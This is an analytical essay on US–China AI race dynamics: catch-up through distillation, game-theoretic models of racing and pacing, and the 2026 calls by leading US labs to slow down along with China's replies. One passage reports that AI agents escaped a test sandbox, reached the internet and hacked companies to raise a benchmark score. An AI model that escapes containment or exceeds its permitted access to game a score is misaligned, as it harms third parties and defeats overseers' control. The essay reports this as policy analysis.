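| 0 | 2 | Stays 6 months behind | Stays 6 months behind |
| 3 | 1.5 | Settles 5 months behind | Settles 2 months behind |
| 6 | 1 | Settles 3 months behind | Draws level after 1.4 years |
| 9 | 0.5 | Draws level after 2.8 years | Draws level after 0.9 years |

The top row describes Chinese progress that is literally "indexed" to American progress, in mtslive's phrase. DeepSeek's inventions rule that row out. China's unaided pace is also probably slower than the American one, because otherwise Chinese labs should have caught up by now with the help of what they copy. That leaves a wide range, and whether the restraint claim is true depends on where in that range China falls.

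Some claims about China conflict in this model. Ryan Fedasiuk, who wants to stop China from freeriding, also wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A follower that has really caught up has nothing left to copy, so it would have to do research as fast as the leader to stay level. A freerider can look level for a few weeks after a release, but it will then fall behind again.

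Measures against copying would lower s, which would widen the lead without changing r. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that a crackdown on distillation and chip loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to restrict, so it has an interest in this policy. In the illustration, if s falls to a quarter, the lead grows to 24 months. If the leader then slowed to 4, the follower would take about 5.5 years to catch up, instead of 1.4. It would still catch up eventually, because its own research would be faster.

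### How to estimate China's unaided pace

The cleanest way to estimate r would be to cut off all copying and see what happened. In the illustration, the follower's pace would drop from 12 to 6 at once, and its lag would grow by six months in the first year. If r were 9, the lag would grow by only three months, so a year of good data would distinguish the two cases.

Chinese labs began to lose some access to American models in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. Someone familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. This is the best evidence so far that losing access slows a Chinese lab down, but it comes from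 anonymous sources and concerns a delay of weeks. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

The cut-off is also incomplete. Moonshot has started distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to the same Reuters investigation (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described many Chinese companies doing the same. A lab that switches from Claude to Gemini may lose little, so the delays may understate how much it depends on American models overall.

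Washington has made the test even harder to interpret by restricting Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two measures as one source of pressure. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. That would be a much larger slowdown than the one at Z.ai, but it would come from a shortage of chips.

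Chips make r hard to define. A Chinese lab's own research runs largely on American chips, and better access to them would raise r. Egypt Independent reported a complaint by Alibaba's Lin that American companies were putting "massive compute" into next-generation research while Chinese ones were stretched thin. In January 2026 officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave themselves only a slim chance of catching up, though one analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). If the chip shortage is keeping r low, r could rise during an American slowdown as Huawei's production grows.

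A lab could also estimate r by training two copies of a model, one with American outputs and one without, and comparing them. Chinese labs may well have done this privately, but a lab that published a large difference would give its accusers evidence. mtslive proposes a public measure of how much of each foreign release derives from American models, and cites a rough estimate for K3 by the researcher Gavin Leech, but doesn't know how confident Leech is in it.

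If China relied entirely on copying, faster American progress would leave the lag at the same number of months. If r were substantial and fixed, the lag would grow, because Chinese labs' own research would cover a smaller part of each year's progress. In the illustration, a leader that doubled its pace to 24 would increase its lead from six months to nine. thezvi thinks American progress has sped up ("the months are denser now"), yet the lag has not clearly grown. That could mean that Chinese labs mostly copy, or that their own research has sped up too. Estimates of the lag for a single model differ by as much as five months, which is too imprecise to tell which explanation is right.

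### When the leader keeps its best models private

A follower can distil only the models it can use. If American labs hold every model back for three months, the follower in the illustration settles six months behind the best public model and nine months behind the best private one. Once it has adjusted, it moves at 12 units a year again, so a fixed delay sets it back once but doesn't slow it permanently.

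To slow the follower permanently, the leader would have to let its public models improve more slowly than its private ones. If the public models improved by 8 units a year and the private ones by 12, the follower would settle at 8 units a year and the real lead would keep growing. mtslive suggests that American labs could coordinate to do this and preserve their lead. But private research would not slow down, so this would do little to address worries about what the labs are building in private.

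Hacking ability offers a partial test of how much Chinese models depend on American ones, because American labs restrict what their models will do in that area. If Moonshot depended on American models' answers to train K3, K3 should be weakest where those answers were hardest to get. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. However, K3 was also far behind in difficult mathematics, which American models discuss freely, so Moonshot may have worked less on both subjects.

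American models can still help Chinese labs when they are kept private. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, but it publicly described how the model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Chinese labs could not copy the model's answers, but they now knew that the approach worked and had a new reason to pursue it. Keeping a model private also makes its weights more valuable to a thief. Toner told the Senate that a 2024 RAND analysis had found many areas where frontier labs could improve their security immediately.

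## When rivals have reason to slow down together

A leader's speed can endanger both sides. If a very capable AI system escaped human control, the country that built it would suffer along with its rival, so each country might have a selfish reason to slow down. In models that add this shared danger to a race, American restraint could lead to Chinese restraint without a treaty. But in the most detailed of these models, the follower doesn't slow down until it has caught up.

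### Close races and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

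Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If its lead is 0.2, the chance is 60%.

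A leader that let its rival close the gap would therefore make the race more dangerous. But the teams in this model can't slow down, because their capabilities are fixed and they choose only how many precautions to take.

### What pacing is worth

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can develop). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could strike at any time. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, can grow as the more advanced firm gets further above the threshold, but doesn't depend on the other firm's position.

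A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits of

exp(aA − bB)

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. Since a is larger than b, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. They can pace, which here means developing at speed g so that they stay on the threshold. Their profits then grow at g(a − b) a year without any risk. If they discount future profits at rate r, pacing is worth

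1/(r − g(a − b))

times their current annual profit. If they both race at speed 1 instead, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but they may lose everything. With a constant hazard of λ above the threshold, racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (a − b))

Comparing the two shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, pacing is better for both once the hazard reaches 0.1 a year, or a little under a 10% chance of disaster in the first year. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same condition applies. Nobody has measured a, b or λ for AI, so these numbers only illustrate how the model works.

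Firms may still race when pacing would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing its own plan alone. They find three ranges:

| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Under 0.10 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
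| Above (1 − g)a | Over 0.25 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)a, but it gets some of that back if its rival slows down too, because the rival's progress would have hurt its profits. In the middle range, a firm does best to race against a rival that will always race, and to pace with one that will pace once they are level. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

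Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10.

### The follower catches up first

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races at full speed until it draws level. The leader may also race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then it stops and waits for either its rival or the threshold to catch up. Once the firms are level, they pace together, pausing first if they are above the threshold. If they are too far above it, they keep racing because waiting would take too long.

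The follower can race without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's position. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and at the threshold, and it drops to half speed. The follower will need 14 months to catch up, and until then it will act just as it would if it never meant to slow down. If the United States slowed down and China responded in this way, Washington would see no Chinese restraint for more than a year and couldn't tell from China's speed whether any was coming.

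Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much a leader loses if it slows down and its rival does not. In their example, the leader slows down until its rival draws level, finds that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. Its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received if it had never slowed down, though it had only a small lead to give up.

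A larger lead is worth more, so a leader may refuse to wait for a follower that is far behind. With the numbers used above and a discount rate of 30% a year, joint pacing is worth five years of current profit. The model then gives these results for a leader on the threshold:

| Hazard a year | Value of joint racing (years of current profit) | Largest lead the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | None |
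| 0.12 | 4.5 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 11 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 26 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | Any |

With a lead of seven months, about what the United States has now, the leader would wait if the hazard were above roughly 0.13.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms have the same top speed. Chinese labs may have a different top speed from American ones if some of their progress comes from copying American AI models. In the catch-up illustration, a leader that slowed down moderately slowed its follower too and stayed ahead. If that describes China better, American restraint would slow Chinese labs sooner than Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts. But the two countries might never draw level, and the follower in the model doesn't start to hold back by choice until they do.

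### Secrecy and trust

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn for months that a company has broken its restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model. Each firm paces as long as its rival's public models are consistent with pacing, and races forever once they are not. A firm that cheats can race undetected until it releases its first faster model. With a one-year delay and g at 0.5, it gains a six-month lead, which it keeps even after its rival starts to race.

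In the example, pacing survives delays of up to about eight months when the hazard is 0.12, and up to about 22 months when it is 0.15. Companies usually release a finished model sooner than that. But a secret military programme might never release its models, and pacing would then be safe from cheating only if the hazard were above 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the testing group METR, could shorten the delay.

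More information makes races safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of the bargain. It makes races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams use it to work out how many precautions they can drop and still win.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing a technology but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, however, both may race until disaster strikes. Even if they learn quickly, each would prefer to stop second.

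A firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can then make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

Both papers are about firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in footnotes that the results may apply to the United States and China. Restraint should be easier for governments, because a firm in these models loses only its profits in a disaster, while a government would also count the lives of its citizens. Rivalry between states may also be fiercer than rivalry between firms, which would mean a higher b. A higher b lowers the hazard at which joint pacing becomes worthwhile, because each side gains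 more from the other's restraint. It doesn't change the upper cutoff, so fierce rivals would still have to trust each other over a wide range of hazards.

A bigger problem is that the firms in the models agree on how dangerous AI is. If the United States thought the hazard was 0.3 a year and China thought it was 0.05, the United States would want to slow down regardless of what China did, and China would want to race.

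### Slowing down in a crowd

Both countries have more than one AI developer, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. The race covers a dangerous period, from when AI can do machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main scenario, the racing labs use half their compute for this research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from another group's scenario.

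If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the others slow down only partway. A lab that slows down improves its rivals' chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a disaster. But in a crowded race, its slowdown can also make each month of head start more valuable to them, which gives them a reason to speed up.

When one of N evenly matched labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs it is 3, which is exactly the prize in Gan's scenario, so the rivals there don't react to a small slowdown. With four labs it is 8. Treating the United States and China as two players therefore makes rivals look more likely to follow a slowdown than they would be among half a dozen companies.

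Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if each published its capability research immediately, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, labs publish late and withhold much of their research. But by the same logic, fast copying by Chinese labs makes racing less rewarding for American ones.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states rather than firms. Each state decides once whether to pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it. Their choices depend on:

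- the leader's advantage in capability, Δ
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner
- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- uncertainty about the technology, σ, which gives the weaker side more of a chance

A state that pauses takes every precaution, and may still get there first. One that races goes faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which costs both states C. Roussel and colleagues find four situations:

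| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control would be so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of disaster, especially when the states are level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

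In the paper's main example, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the states are level, a joint pause is stable once C reaches 1.6, meaning that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if C were at least 8.9. Between those values, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

American restraint would fail under subversion, in which the leader pauses but the follower races. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It will then pause whatever the follower does and however small C is. The follower has a 5% chance of winning if it pauses too, but 18% if it races while the leader pauses. It has almost nothing to lose, so it races unless C is at least 3.9. In Roussel and colleagues' model, then, a larger lead makes the follower less willing to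 pause and the leader more willing, because a leader that pauses usually still wins. The opposite holds for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pausing means giving up the lead.

How much does all this depend on the 15%? Roussel and colleagues chose that figure from surveys of experts. They report that typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. For states that are level, the assumed risk changes the results like this:

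| Risk when the winner races | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause easier but a lone pause much harder. The model assumes that precautions directly reduce speed, so a state that takes a 30% risk also gains twice as much extra speed as one that takes 15%. A rival that pauses alone is therefore more likely to lose. If racing were twice as dangerous but no faster, pausing alone would become easier.

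Treating the choice as either pausing or racing also makes a joint pause look easier than it would be. A government could announce a pause and then drop a few precautions. Small cuts in precautions add little danger and gain some speed, so even states that would never race openly are tempted to make them. If states can make cuts of any size, evenly matched rivals need a C of about 4, rather than 1.6, to keep to a full pause.

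Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly American opinion polls, open letters from researchers, and the creation of government safety institutes, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders think. Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

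The follower's response depends heavily on how much it wants to win. If W were 0.5 instead of 1, the C at which the distant follower pauses would fall from 3.9 to about 1.5. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, W may be low for China, and China would be more likely to reciprocate American restraint. An American sprint might raise W. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

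*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a player thinks its own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. If your rival is certain to build the dangerous system anyway, you face the same danger whether or not you race, so only the prize affects your choice. Restraint works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a leader that stops lowers the risk, at least until its rival catches up.

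### What people do in simulated races

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing best. In their main example, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race for a large prize, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe once the risk of a setback passed 33%, but safe behaviour became dominant only above 78%. Between those levels, unsafe developers did better individually, so everybody copied them.

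Real people are less predictable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs. The race lasted at least five rounds, and in each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The player who got further won a prize, but the more often the winner had played unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

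Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. But the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players often answered caution with caution, which is encouraging for the restraint claim. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks than those who were behind, which suggests that the follower will be the last to slow down, though the evidence for this difference was less consistent. Neither pattern was among the predictions the experiment was designed to test. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when they share the danger.

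The longest series of AI race games is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise developed by researchers in Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policies and how to divide its AI research, and it could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then worked out the results, partly by rolling dice.

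In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams the chance to delay releasing the most powerful AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop that AI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The follower cannot attack in any of the models above. If such attacks are realistic, a leader might have to slow down to avoid being attacked, as well as to avoid a disaster.

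These games are more useful for generating ideas than for measuring how governments behave. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players were in Britain or the United States, so the Chinese team's decisions mainly reflect what Westerners expect of Beijing. The rules may also have encouraged cheating. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to defect, which suggested defecting to players who might not have thought of it. Players also had only a game to lose when they gambled with humanity's future.

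## How China and the United States answered the 2026 calls to slow down

In the second half of 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. This episode is the closest available test of whether rivals slow down when the leader does. It is a weak test, because the companies slowed down much less than they called for and the American government opposed the idea. Chinese officials and advisers mostly replied that development should continue.

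### From a petition to a delay

The first large public call came in late July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they wanted Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

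A security failure had just made the subject urgent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) noted that on the same day the company reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

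On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the fullest argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason for slowing down was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make their models safer.

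Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

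Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself.

According to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argued that the democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. This argument treats China's pace as fixed, but an American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs to the extent that they learn from American models.

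In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) came close to this point when discussing why Anthropic tries to be the leading company, conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader should be able to slow the field somewhat by easing off. But the passage is about AI companies in general, and Amodei did not apply it to China.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf did not think the industry should set its own pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals that the industry was discussing, and predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on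 one.

On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But Amodei described a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and OpenAI said it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

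### What American labs actually slowed

The clearest delays were at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | What it did | Reason | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused model training | Its agents had hacked other companies | Weeks to months in all, including failed training runs |
| OpenAI | Cancelled a release | Safety concerns | Included above |
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks |
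| Anthropic | Waits before using a new model to improve later ones | Concern about self-improvement | 14 days |

The estimate of OpenAI's losses comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Those losses resulted mostly from accidents rather than restraint. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause, and the company would presumably have continued if its agents had behaved as intended. Cancelling a release keeps a model from customers but does not necessarily slow the research behind it.

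*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". That would be a more deliberate step, but its importance depends on how much OpenAI slowed and for how long, and the quotation includes neither detail.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). But the delay applies to a model nobody outside Anthropic has used, and the company kept selling its existing models.

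*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But if one American lab pauses and another does not, the pause hardly changes the American frontier, and Chinese labs have as much catching up to do as before.

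The 14-day wait is a smaller concession. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the wait it thinks everyone should observe. One would expect this of a company that is willing to slow down but afraid to do so alone.

### Chinese replies

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing it. In that reply, Guo neither agreed to slow down nor ruled it out. Qi (2026) reported the reply in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

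The experts Qi interviewed were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, thought companies struggling to stay ahead were trying to use the calls to hold everyone else back, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought American companies were making excuses for investing so much without gaining an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, blamed an American habit of assuming other countries will do to the United States what it would do to them.

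Ma's prediction was too strong, since Anthropic did delay its next model, about ten weeks later. But Amodei had given Chinese readers reason to be suspicious. He called for slower progress and, in the same essay, urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. A Chinese lab that took the essay at face value would have expected American companies to slow down and its own supply of chips and training data to shrink.

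The suspicion was also older than the essay. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were already saying the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. People who believed this would probably have read any later American proposal the same way.

Global Times picks its experts, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of the range of Chinese opinion. A forum in Hong Kong on 2 December gives a slightly fuller picture. Faisal's account of the forum relies on a South China Morning Post report from the next day.

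Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount". Gao said China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace. Gong wanted evidence and market forces to decide it, with strict safety requirements like those for civil aviation.

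Gao allowed one exception, for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Amodei has a similar fear of AI that improves itself faster than people can understand it. So the two might be able to agree on a rule for self-improving AI even though they disagree about the general pace. The forum's panellists spent much of their time on self-improvement and agreed that the industry was already dealing with it.

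The most cautious Chinese speaker was Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and moderated the panel. Xue warned that leading companies might not know in advance when one of their models would break through the limits they had set for it. That is an argument for preparing before such a model exists, but not a call to slow down.

Xi Jinping is China's highest-level supporter of joint action. When he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). He didn't mention speed. He had also asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, before the employees' petition or any American lab's announcement of a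 delay, so his position can't have been a response to either.

### What the two governments agreed

In Washington, the most common objection to slowing down was that the United States would lose its lead. Qi noted that in September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because it would erode the country's advantage over China, and said that the industry could regulate itself. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted labs to be accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, recalled that Trump had said beating China was the main thing that mattered in the AI race.

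Johnson objected to a moratorium, but Amodei had proposed only slowing down, and by no more than the American lead. The objection still applies to a slowdown if the lead is shorter than people think, or if a company that has slowed down finds it hard to speed up again.

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after the September essay. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but experts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) considered such steps important because they could stop problems from escalating.

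Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

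Neither agreement requires either country to slow down. A government can report accidents and keep a person in charge of its missiles while its companies train models as fast as they can. The agreements may make a later bargain about speed easier, because officials will have met and built some trust. But Beijing couldn't use a hotline for incidents to check whether American labs were keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei's evaluators might be able to check this, if both countries accepted them.

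From Beijing, the United States as a whole didn't look restrained. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres. A Chinese official would have had good reason to give that rule more weight than Anthropic's essays, since the rule immediately affected Chinese companies. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, as saying that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

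### Did Chinese AI slow down?

There is little sign that Chinese companies slowed down because American ones had talked about doing so. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a month after Amodei's essay. Alibaba and Tencent spent about three times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, but the quarter ended only 18 days after the essay, and companies order chips months ahead. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had at least one other likely cause, the American safeguards against distillation.

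Any response to Anthropic's delay would take much longer to appear. Pre-training takes months, so a model that Anthropic starts training in January instead of November will probably come out well into 2027. Until then, Chinese labs will see the same American models as they would have without the delay.

Even a complete American halt of six weeks would be hard to detect. In the catch-up illustration, where the follower starts six months behind and does half of its own research, a six-week halt would shrink the leader's lead to 4.7 months and slow the follower by about a tenth. Published estimates of how far the same Chinese model lags differ by as much as five months, so neither change would show up in them.

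The slowdown also coincided with the tighter American limits on distillation and foreign data centres. If Chinese releases become less frequent in 2027, a shortage of chips or American training data could explain the change at least as well as a decision to match American restraint.

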